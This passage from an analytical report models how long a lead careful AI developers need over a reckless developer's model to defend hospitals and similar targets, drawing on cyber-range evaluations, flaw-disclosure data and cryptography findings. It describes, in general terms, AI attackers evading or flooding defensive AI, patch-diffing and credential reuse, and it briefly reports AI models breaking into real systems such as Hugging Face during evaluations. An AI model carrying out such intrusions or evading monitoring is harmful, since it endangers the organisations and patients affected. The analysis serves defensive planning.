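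Ranking systems by a single number for strength can even give the wrong order. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested a small model called alias2-mini on simulated networks. On one set of networks, it captured none of the targets as an attacker but defended as well as Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.6. On a more complex company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus did, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as when there was no defender. So a defender may need no lead on one network and a large one on another, even though a general benchmark would give the same ratio of ability for both.

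### When the attacker wears down the defense

So far θ has been a fixed property of the domain. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono 2026) makes it depend on what the attacker does. The paper starts from Tullock's formula and assumes that the attacker's investment in AI makes attacks stronger. The investment also makes each unit of defensive AI less effective, because the attacker studies the defenses and works around them. For example, the attacker invests in evading a hospital's AI if it is good at spotting intruders, and floods it with alarms if it is good at sorting real alarms from false ones.

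We can see what this does to the required lead by putting one of Bono's examples into the formula. Suppose θ equals θ₀/(1 + β*A*), where *A* is the attacker's strength and β says how quickly the defense wears down. With *m* at 1, the defender then needs strength of

((1 − ε)/(εθ₀)) × *A*(1 + β*A*)

The strength the defender needs grows in proportion to *A* when β*A* is small, as before, but with the square of *A* when β*A* is large. In the second case, if the attacker doubles its strength, the defender must quadruple its own. The requirement grows more slowly in Bono's full model because the attacker's gains in raw power diminish.

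Defenders could use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker finds them. Bono argues that this reduces the problem but does not remove it, because an attacker can change its methods immediately, while a defender has to make changes that are safe for a working system. Sharing information is a more promising remedy. In the model, a defender divides its effort among the points it protects, so its defense of each one can shrink toward zero as the number of points grows. If everything learned at one point also improves detection at all the others, the number of points no longer matters. Hospitals might therefore gain more from reporting attacks to one another than from a better AI model, though each has an incentive to let others do the reporting.

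### The risk floor

In all these versions, enough strength can bring the attacker's chance of success as close to zero as anyone wants. Some risks don't respond to a better model, such as the danger to a hospital that is still waiting to replace its old servers. The risk floor, *p*₀, is the chance of a successful attack that remains however capable the defender's AI becomes. Adding it gives

*P* = *p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)/(1 + θ*r*^*m*)

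and the required ratio becomes

*r* = ((1 − ε)/((ε − *p*₀)θ))^(1/*m*)

The floor uses up part of the acceptable risk, so the defender must keep all other risk within the remainder. The examples below hold θ and *m* at 1 and the limit at 1 percent.

| Risk floor | Required ratio | Lead, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 24 months |
| 0.5% | 198 | 27 months |
| 0.9% | 990 | 36 months |
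| 0.99% | 9,900 | 48 months |
| 1% or more | none is enough | none is enough |

A floor of half the limit requires only one more doubling. The requirement rises steeply only when the floor is close to the limit, and once the floor reaches the limit, no finite lead is enough.

This separates two claims people make when they say the required lead "grows without bound". One is that the required lead rises as offense gets easier. That is true in the formula, since *r* goes to infinity as θ goes to zero, but some finite lead is enough for any θ above zero. With *m* at 1, even a millionfold advantage for offense adds only about six years. That may be unattainable in practice, but the careful developers would at least gain something from every month they added. The other claim, that no lead would be enough, doesn't follow from easy offense alone and is true only if the floor is at or above the limit.

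The two cases call for different responses. Without a floor, doubling a ratio of 99 cuts the attacker's chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and doubling it again cuts the chance to 0.25 percent. With a floor of 0.5 percent, the same two doublings cut the chance from 1.5 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.75 percent. If defenders see their returns shrinking like this, they should spend less on a better model and more on fixing whatever causes the floor.

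A longer lead in months can lower the floor itself, because it gives the hospital time to replace its old servers. A higher ratio of capability would not remove the part of the floor that those servers cause.

The formula with a floor describes a single contest, so repeated attacks need their own calculation. It also treats θ, *m* and *p*₀ as known, but in most domains nobody has measured any of them. The floor is also hard to establish by testing. If the true floor is 0.5 percent, a hundred simulated attacks would probably all fail, even if the simulation were perfect.

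### What happens when both sides get stronger

The basic formula depends only on the ratio of strengths, so if Alder's and Birch's models both become ten times as strong, the attacker's chance of success stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that in many conflicts, strengthening both sides equally would change that chance.

They point out that a definition like "offense needs a ratio of 3 to 1" implicitly assumes the ratio is the same at every level of spending. If $3 million of attacking forces can just beat $1 million of defending forces, then $6 million can just beat $2 million. But suppose the defender is building a wall along its border. An attacker can walk around half a wall, so doubling the spending to complete it much more than doubles the protection.

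Their model of software works in a similar way. A system has *N* flaws, and the attacker and the defender both search for them. A flaw that the attacker finds and the defender misses is a zero-day, meaning a flaw that those responsible for fixing it do not yet know about. One unit of effort finds one flaw. If the attacker puts in *A* units and the defender *D* units, with neither exceeding *N*, the attacker can expect to end up with

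*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero-days. The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and the two sides always search equally hard. With one unit of effort each, the attacker can expect 0.99 zero-days. With 10 units each it can expect 9, and with 50 units each, 25. After that the number falls, to 9 with 90 units each and to zero with 100. It rises at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaws when they search only a little, so nearly every flaw the attacker finds is a zero-day. It falls later because the defender has found almost everything, which leaves few flaws for the attacker to find alone.

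The effort an attacker needs follows the same pattern. An attacker needs two units of effort to expect one zero-day when the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, but has to find all 100 to expect one when the defender has found 99.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model helps with an older dispute over whether defenders gain much by finding flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that they gain little, because attackers are unlikely to find the same flaws. In the model, he is right while both sides find few flaws but wrong once defenders can find most of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe saw AI as a way to get from the first situation to the second, because better tools have the same effect as more effort by both sides.

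The model simplifies by assuming that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern still holds if returns to effort diminish, and that the defender benefits if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Two AI tools trained in similar ways might well find more of the same flaws than two human experts would. New flaws are a more serious problem, because defenders then have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that even security fixes can introduce flaws, and that some attacks combine several flaws, so simply counting them can mislead.

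Growth ends up helping the defense only if the defender can cover every way in and complete coverage of each one stops the attack there. Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting. On average, one missile in a hundred gets through. Ten missiles therefore produce 0.1 expected hits and a thousand produce ten, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. Adding interceptors never makes the defense complete, partly because they would get in one another's way.

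### A hundred flaws and one way in

An average number of zero-days is the wrong measure if a single one is enough for a disaster. We can instead calculate the chance that the attacker gets at least one. This illustration is an extension of Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea and doesn't appear in their paper. Suppose the attacker finds each of *N* flaws with probability *a*, the defender finds each with probability *d*, and all these discoveries are independent. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed is

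*P* = 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^*N*

The second column of the table gives this chance for 100 flaws when both sides are equally good. The other columns show what the defender would need to bring it down to 1 percent. The comparison of efforts is based on the assumption that each unit of searching finds the same fraction of the remaining flaws, so someone who finds half the flaws would find three-quarters with twice the effort.

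| Attacker's chance of finding each flaw | *P* if the defender is equally good | Defender's chance needed for *P* = 1% | Search effort needed, relative to the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | 0.99 | 460 times |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 0.9998 | 12 times |
| 0.99 | 63% | 0.9999 | 2 times |
| 0.999 | 9.5% | 0.9999 | 1.3 times |

If the attacker and defender are equally able and each finds about half of the flaws, the defender is almost certain to fail. Even when both find 99 percent, the attacker succeeds 63 percent of the time, because on average it finds about one flaw that the defender missed. When both find 99.9 percent, the risk is 9.5 percent. It falls to 1 percent only when both find all but about one flaw in ten thousand.

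The required lead follows a different path from the risk. An attacker that finds each flaw with a probability below one in ten thousand is within the limit even if nobody defends. If it finds one flaw in a hundred, the defender has to search 460 times as hard as the attacker, which takes nearly nine doublings of search ability. Against an attacker that finds half the flaws, the defender needs 3.6 doublings, or 13 months if search ability doubles every 3.6 months. Against one that finds 99 percent, the defender needs only one doubling, which is within the lead that the best closed models already have over open ones. So a lead that is much too short while AI is mediocre at finding flaws could be long enough later, if the software and its flaws stay the same.

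That condition is hard to meet because software changes all the time. The illustration also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, whereas the last few are probably much harder. It assumes that any single flaw is enough for an attacker to cause a disaster, which is often too pessimistic. Finally, it counts a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but Birch's model can use the flaw until hospitals install the patch, and can study the patch to work out what it fixes.

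## Hardened networks: where a small lead may be enough

The calculation with a hundred flaws assumed that any one of them would let an attacker cause a disaster. Hardening means changing a system in advance so that attacks on it fail more often or do less harm, and much of it works by making that assumption false. On a well-built hospital network, a flaw in the website gives Birch's model control of only the web server. To shut down emergency care, the model still has to find the machines it depends on, reach them, get permission to change them, and avoid notice throughout.

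A hospital can start by exposing fewer services to the internet. An attack can begin at any service that accepts connections from anyone online, such as a remote login page, and many organizations run services that nobody uses anymore. The hospital can also divide its network so that a computer at the reception desk cannot connect to an infusion pump. And it can replace passwords, which people reuse and leave in files, with credentials that depend on a physical device, expire after a few hours and give access only to the systems their holder needs.

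None of this requires a better model than the attacker's, though a good model speeds it up. Staff at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of the institute's research platform. They found and fixed several, including one in the cloud settings that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Nobody had noticed that mistake before, even though the institute studies hacking.

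*Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may not be able to afford the best AI across their whole network, while attackers can afford to aim it at one part. Dividing the network reduces this problem by creating a few gates that every serious attack has to pass. The hospital can then spend most of its money on the gates and accept weaker protection for the reception desk.

### What a proof covers

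The strongest kind of gate is software mathematically proved to meet its specification, a precise statement of what the software must and must not do. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input the specification allows for, so an attacker can't break the proven property by searching longer or more cleverly.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the part of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research institute NICTA completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. Later proofs showed that a system following this specification can keep programs from interfering with one another. The US defense research agency DARPA tried the approach on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems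 program (HACMS), which began in 2012. In one test, professional hackers were given control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer and had six weeks to reach the flight controls. The isolation between the parts was enough to stop them, although most of the helicopter's software had no proof behind it.

The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take some 90,000 person-years, which is why people have proved gates correct rather than whole systems. AI is reducing the work required. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) gave general-purpose language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, and on 27 percent in Lean, a proof checker that mathematicians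 also use. Most of the tasks were short functions, much smaller than a kernel. By the middle of 2026, though, AI systems were producing machine-checkable proofs of new results in research mathematics.

Proofs also reduce how much the careful developer has to trust its own model. A small, well-understood program checks each proof, so the AI that wrote it does not have to be honest. Alder could therefore use a model for this work before it had finished checking the model for misalignment, as long as it kept the model isolated and people decided what to prove.

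That last condition is hard to meet. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out, in discussing claimed attacks on ciphers, that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is stated, and that human experts often have to check the statement. If the hospital's specification fails to rule out an attack, that attack will work even though the proof holds. Proofs about software also usually assume that the hardware behaves as documented. In 2018 researchers showed that many processors leaked secrets through small differences in timing, which a proof about program code would not have ruled out. And if Birch's model logs in with a doctor's stolen credentials, even a correct system will let it in.

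### Why a long attack helps the defender

Separate networks and narrow permissions force an attacker to take many steps, and each step is a chance for the defender to notice. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, each step escapes notice with probability 0.9, and one alarm is enough to stop the attack. The chance that the whole attack goes unnoticed is

0.9³² ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percent. If each step escapes notice with probability 0.99, the figure is about 72 percent.

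The next table gives the share of steps the defender must notice to keep the chance of a successful attack to 1 percent, for attacks of different lengths and for an attacker that tries repeatedly.

| Steps in the attack | One attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| 5 | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 10 | 37% | 60% | 75% |
| 32 | 13% | 25% | 35% |

A defender who misses 87 percent of an attacker's steps can still hold a single 32-step attack to a 1 percent chance of success. Repeated attempts make a one-step attack nearly impossible to guard against, but for a 32-step attack they only raise the share of steps the defender must catch from 13 percent to about a third.

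We can translate this into a lead by treating each step as a contest of the kind in the earlier formula, in which the attacker goes unnoticed with probability 1/(1 + θ*r*^*m*). The attacker now has to win *n* of these in a row, so the defender needs a ratio of strengths of

*r* = ((ε^(−1/*n*) − 1)/θ)^(1/*m*)

With a limit of 1 percent and *m* at 1, the defender must be at least 99/θ times as strong as the attacker for a single step, and 0.155/θ times as strong for 32 steps. If neither side has an advantage at each step (θ = 1), a defender one-sixth as strong as the attacker can still contain it over 32 steps.

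Detection is probably harder than that. If an attacker as strong as the defender escapes notice at 90 percent of steps, the required ratio is 1.4, or a lead of less than two months at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. At 99 percent, the ratio is 15 and the lead is 14 months. The present lead of three to seven months would be enough if an equally strong attacker escaped notice at no more than about 92 to 96 percent of steps. A difference of a few percentage points in this rate can therefore determine whether a small lead is enough, and nobody has measured the rate on real hospital networks.

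The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which is its weakest point. Suppose that in one attack in twenty, the model gets an administrator's login and everything it does afterwards looks like maintenance. If the defender's monitoring cannot tell the attack from real maintenance, the chance of success is at least about 5 percent, however many steps the attack has. The defender also has to deal with false alarms. If a hospital's computers log a million ordinary events a day and one in a thousand triggers an alarm, someone has to sort through a thousand alarms a day to find a real attack.

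### Attacks on networks that nobody was defending

The 32 steps are those of an attack on The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models. They run from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and results were still improving at that limit. TokenFeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that a later version succeeded in six in ten attempts.

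This network had no security staff or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The chance of escaping notice was in effect 1 at every step, the only case in which a longer attack gives defenders no better chance of detecting it. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether well-defended networks would withstand its attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of passive, vulnerable systems may soon be too easy to be informative, and that evaluators need to include active defenders.

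AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its runs that finished. The range's hardening had completely stopped the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July.

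The models also went beyond known tricks by forming and testing hypotheses about the network and by building or repairing their own tools. Constantin notes that AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. This behavior is close to one of the conditions in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* for rating a model's hacking ability "Critical", which is that the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

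The result is still weaker evidence against hardening than it looks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limitations AISI reported. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team monitoring the network and responding to attacks. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after breaking in, though without login credentials. The range was also smaller than most company networks, so it had fewer ways in but was also easier to navigate. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right condition for judging a reckless developer's system.

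The median run took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A security team would have had that long to stop the attack, so a team that reviews its alarms every morning might have caught the older model and missed the newer one. The median cost fell from $429 to $168, so the $1 million a month in our example would pay for about 6,000 attempts a month. If a real attack were as long as the one on The Last Ones, the defenders would have to notice about a third of its steps and respond within hours.

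### Attacks on networks that AI was defending

*Cybersecurity AI*, the 2025 study of contests between AI agents, did include defenders. In each of 23 matches, two teams received copies of the same flawed Linux machine. One agent on each team defended its own machine, which it fully controlled, while another attacked the opponent's machine, knowing only its network address. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

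The defending agents patched a flaw about twice as often as the attacking agents got a foothold, but they did much worse under realistic conditions. They fixed a flaw and kept every service running in only 23.9 percent of cases, and did both and also kept the attacker out in 15.2 percent. Many broke something themselves, for example by changing remote-login settings that were fine. Capturing secret files decided only three of the 11 matches that had a winner.

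*Cybersecurity AI* interprets this as near-parity between attack and defense, but the data are also consistent with a clear advantage for either. The rate of footholds exceeded the rate of defenses that kept services running by 4.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13.6 points in favor of defense to 22.3 in favor of attack. Human operators had to step in at times, the model is well over a year old, and some of the researchers work for the company that develops the agents' software. The more useful finding for a hospital is that the attackers got a foothold in 13 of 46 cases but captured an ordinary user's file in only six and gained full control in only one. The time limit explains part of this drop, but one would also expect it if each further step gives an attack another chance to fail.

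The need to keep services running also holds defenders back outside contests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the view of Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC. Chismon says an attacker loses little from a failed attempt, but a defender's AI acts on live systems, where a bad change can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent, and success is hard to check. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. He called safe autonomous defense an unsolved problem and advised organizations to begin with low-risk uses, such as summarizing intelligence for human analysts.

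This weakens the calculation in which one alarm stops an attack. Alder's model may detect Birch's at step 12, but if a hospital manager has to approve disconnecting the pharmacy's computers and takes a day to do it, the attack may be over by then. A better model wouldn't speed up the approval. The hospital could reduce the delay by deciding in advance which machines the defending model is allowed to disconnect without approval, and by making sure staff can reconnect them quickly.

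### The easy ways in

Real attacks in 2026 have mostly been much shorter than 32 steps. Martin reports that during security evaluations over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A set of OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

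An exposed credential lets an attacker skip most of the steps in an attack. If an administrator's password cuts an attack from 32 steps to five, and each step still has a 0.9 probability of going unnoticed, the chance of getting through rises from 3 percent to 59 percent. Offsetting this takes about 12 more months of lead (with *m* at 1 and a 1 percent limit), while changing the password takes a minute once somebody knows it is exposed.

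In November the NCSC gave the best available evidence that such basic measures still work. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them using freely available attack software together with cheap open models. Established good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, and none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change if the makers of the tools started to prioritize stealth.

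If that is right, a hospital that follows good practice needs no lead against most current attackers. However, the statement covers only the attacks the NCSC knew about, and a stealthy attack is less likely to be among them. It also describes criminals and spies with open models. A week later, AISI published the Zero Energy result, and the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC's advice was still to expose less to the internet and to patch faster, in hours if possible.

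So a lead of months helps here mainly by giving organizations time to do what they should have done already. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August open letter in which more than 100 companies, including the main AI developers, told hospitals, water plants and others that they had only months to prepare. Some hospitals will not be ready in time, and Birch's model needs to find only those.

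### Cryptography, where the lead must outlast the switch

Encryption is normally the clearest case of defense having the advantage. Making a key one bit longer doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and adds almost no work for the user's computer. If the attacker's computers become a thousand times faster, ten more bits cancel the gain. As long as trying keys is the best attack, the defender needs no lead in AI.

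A mathematical discovery can change this suddenly. A new method that cuts the attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴ reduces it by a factor of about 18 billion billion. An attacker who can decrypt copied messages, or forge the digital signature on a software update, also skips many of the steps at which a defender might have noticed the attack.

AI has begun to make such discoveries. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, but did not name the affected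 algorithms. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that outsiders do not know whether the weaknesses merely reduce the security of the affected standards or break them completely.

The US standards agency, NIST, has already published the remedy, a set of post-quantum standards that it designed to resist future quantum computers and that rest on different mathematics. According to Anthropic, the weaknesses do not affect these standards. Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 and to switch the most critical systems earlier.

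As with a hospital replacing its servers, users are exposed for any time the switch takes beyond the lead. The lead here is the time between careful developers finding a weakness and a reckless developer's model finding it. A switch that ends in June 2027 takes almost seven months from the announcement, and longer from the discovery. This is about as long as the longest estimate of the careful developers' public lead over open models, though their unreleased models may be further ahead. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, which suggests that a third could do so once it has a model of similar ability. The announcement warns people to switch, but others can also learn from it that there is something to look for.

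Most organizations will take longer than Anthropic and OpenAI, which have large engineering staffs and few old machines. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued with seven other technology companies, supports the US government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible. But a hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer of each scanner and pump. If that takes three years, a seven-month lead leaves the hospital exposed for 29 months. Making Alder's model more capable would shorten this only if the model could speed up the manufacturers' work.

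Finishing the switch in time may not protect secrets, because an attacker can copy encrypted records now and read them after finding a weakness. The mathematician Michele Mosca put this as an inequality for quantum computers. If records must stay secret for *x* years and the switch takes *y* years, they are at risk if *x* + *y* is greater than the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption. Medical records that must stay private for 30 years would need a lead of more than 30 years. But finishing the switch in time can prevent an attacker from shutting down emergency care with forged commands, because those commands only work on machines that still accept the old signatures.

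A lead is most useful when careful developers find the weakness before anyone depends on the algorithm. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. No production system used HAWK, so nobody had to switch. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is in the middle of choosing new ones. He added that this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

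That possibility is hard to assess. Anthropic has also published theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum algorithms that people are switching to, including ML-KEM. These weaknesses are unrelated to the undisclosed findings. Johnson reports that they are not serious enough to stop using the algorithms, and that the US National Security Agency has announced no plans to abandon ML-KEM. If a later model broke ML-KEM, hospitals would have to start another switch, and the careful developers would need another lead at least as long.

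## Zero-day exploitation: where finding flaws first is not enough

Replacing a weak cipher is slow because every user has to act. Fixing ordinary software flaws, which are far more common, is slow for the same reason. Birch's model would look for unknown flaws (zero-days). Alder's more capable model may find them first, but a hospital stays vulnerable until someone writes a fix and the hospital installs it. Alder's lead has to be long enough for all three steps, and better AI speeds up some of them much more than others.

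### From discovery to installation

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes the usual stages of reporting and fixing a software flaw. Whoever discovers the flaw reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker confirms the flaw, writes and tests a fix, and releases the fix with a short public description. Each organization that uses the software must then check whether the flaw affects its systems, test the fix on them and install it. By convention, the discoverer keeps the details private for 90 days or, if a fix comes out within that time, for about 45 days after the fix.

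Once the fix is out, an attacker no longer has to discover the flaw, because comparing the old and new versions of the software shows what changed. This can take much less skill than discovering the flaw. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that one of its two authors attacked several serious known flaws within hours, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, with the public descriptions of the flaws and the history of the code.

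Alder's lead in discovery therefore protects a hospital only until the release. Suppose it takes *R* months to get from discovery to release, and the hospital takes another *I* months to install the fix. Birch's model becomes able to discover the flaw by itself *L* months after Alder's, and can turn a released fix into an attack immediately. The hospital is then exposed for

*R* + *I* − min(*L*, *R*)

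months. If *R* is 3 and *I* is 5, a lead of one month leaves the hospital exposed for seven months and a lead of three months leaves it exposed for five. A lead of twelve months also leaves it exposed for five. Once the lead is as long as *R*, only faster installation helps.

This assumes Birch's model is already running when the fix comes out. If Birch deploys nothing until month nine, the hospital will have closed this flaw by then. But Alder's model keeps finding flaws, so in month nine the hospital will still lack the fixes from the previous five months.

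### What Anthropic did with its lead

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any it had released, and it gave the model to defenders first. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It shared the model with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in credits for running it. In June it added about 150 organizations, some of them in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

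Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The search method was simple: many copies of the model each examined a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy weeded out trivial results. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a reckless developer could acquire it without trying to.

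Human experts then checked the findings. Contractors reviewed 198 reports before the launch and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them. By late May, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first update on the project, reports that 90.6 percent were real and that 62.4 percent deserved a high or critical rating. The model was good at finding real flaws but tended to overrate their severity.

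Fixing the potential flaws went much more slowly. At launch, the software's maintainers had fully patched less than 1 percent of them. Coopersmith (2026) reported Anthropic's count as of May 22 in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated it to November 2.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
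| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Between these dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At the same pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

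The true backlog is probably smaller. Many reports are recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Some reports are also wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic now puts the share of real findings at 94.2 percent, but that figure covers only findings that outside firms reviewed. It also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

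VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counts fewer fixes, based on the ledger of individual findings that Anthropic also publishes. The ledger marked 202 findings as fixed in early September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Two months later it marked 217, far below the dashboard's 629, but both counts show that flaws are being found much faster than they are fixed. VulnCheck also takes a jump in the ledger's duplicates, from two to 1,670, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. This seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. It would be very useful to know how often outsiders find the same flaws, since that would indicate how soon Birch's model might find them too.

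In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and he objected to Anthropic withholding the details. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal, but it means outsiders must take much of the early record on trust.

These figures leave out the partners' own products. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. Companies can patch code they own without waiting for a volunteer. In three weeks, businesses using Anthropic's Claude Security tool, which ran on a model weaker than Mythos Preview, patched more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

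### Where AI speeds things up

Before these models, writing fixes rarely held defenders back. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a finding by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, that software makers met its deadline for fixing 96.9 percent of the flaws it reported. But Project Zero reported far fewer flaws than an AI can. By May, Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports.

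AI can help with patching too. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to automate scanning and patching (TNW, 2026). Under the scanning program it announced at the same time, a person still has to approve every patch. This check is sensible because AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, as shown in work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode cited by The Hacker News.

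AI has made flaws much easier to find and can make fixes easier to write, but it saves less time when people review those fixes. It speeds up installation even less, because a hospital has to find a time when it can safely take a system offline. If Alder's model finds flaws ten times faster and nothing else changes, reports will mostly wait longer in the maintainers' queue.

### How soon others caught up

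On April 30, about three weeks after the launch, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) adds that GPT-5.5 did better on various shorter hacking tasks, and concludes that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available.

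The flaws Anthropic reported at launch still had more than two months left in the usual 90-day period for fixing them. If OpenAI had been a reckless developer, Anthropic's lead would have ended before most of the fixes existed. Public access to GPT-5.5 came with safeguards against misuse, which slow down human criminals but would not restrain a misaligned model whose developer had removed them.

Some of the lead may not have existed even in April. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports a test in which the security company AISLE showed eight models the part of a program containing one of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. All eight spotted the flaw, including a small open model that is very cheap to run. The test was easier than what Mythos Preview did, because finding the right part of a large program is much of the work. But an attacker can run a cheap model on every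 part, though this produces more false alarms to sort through.

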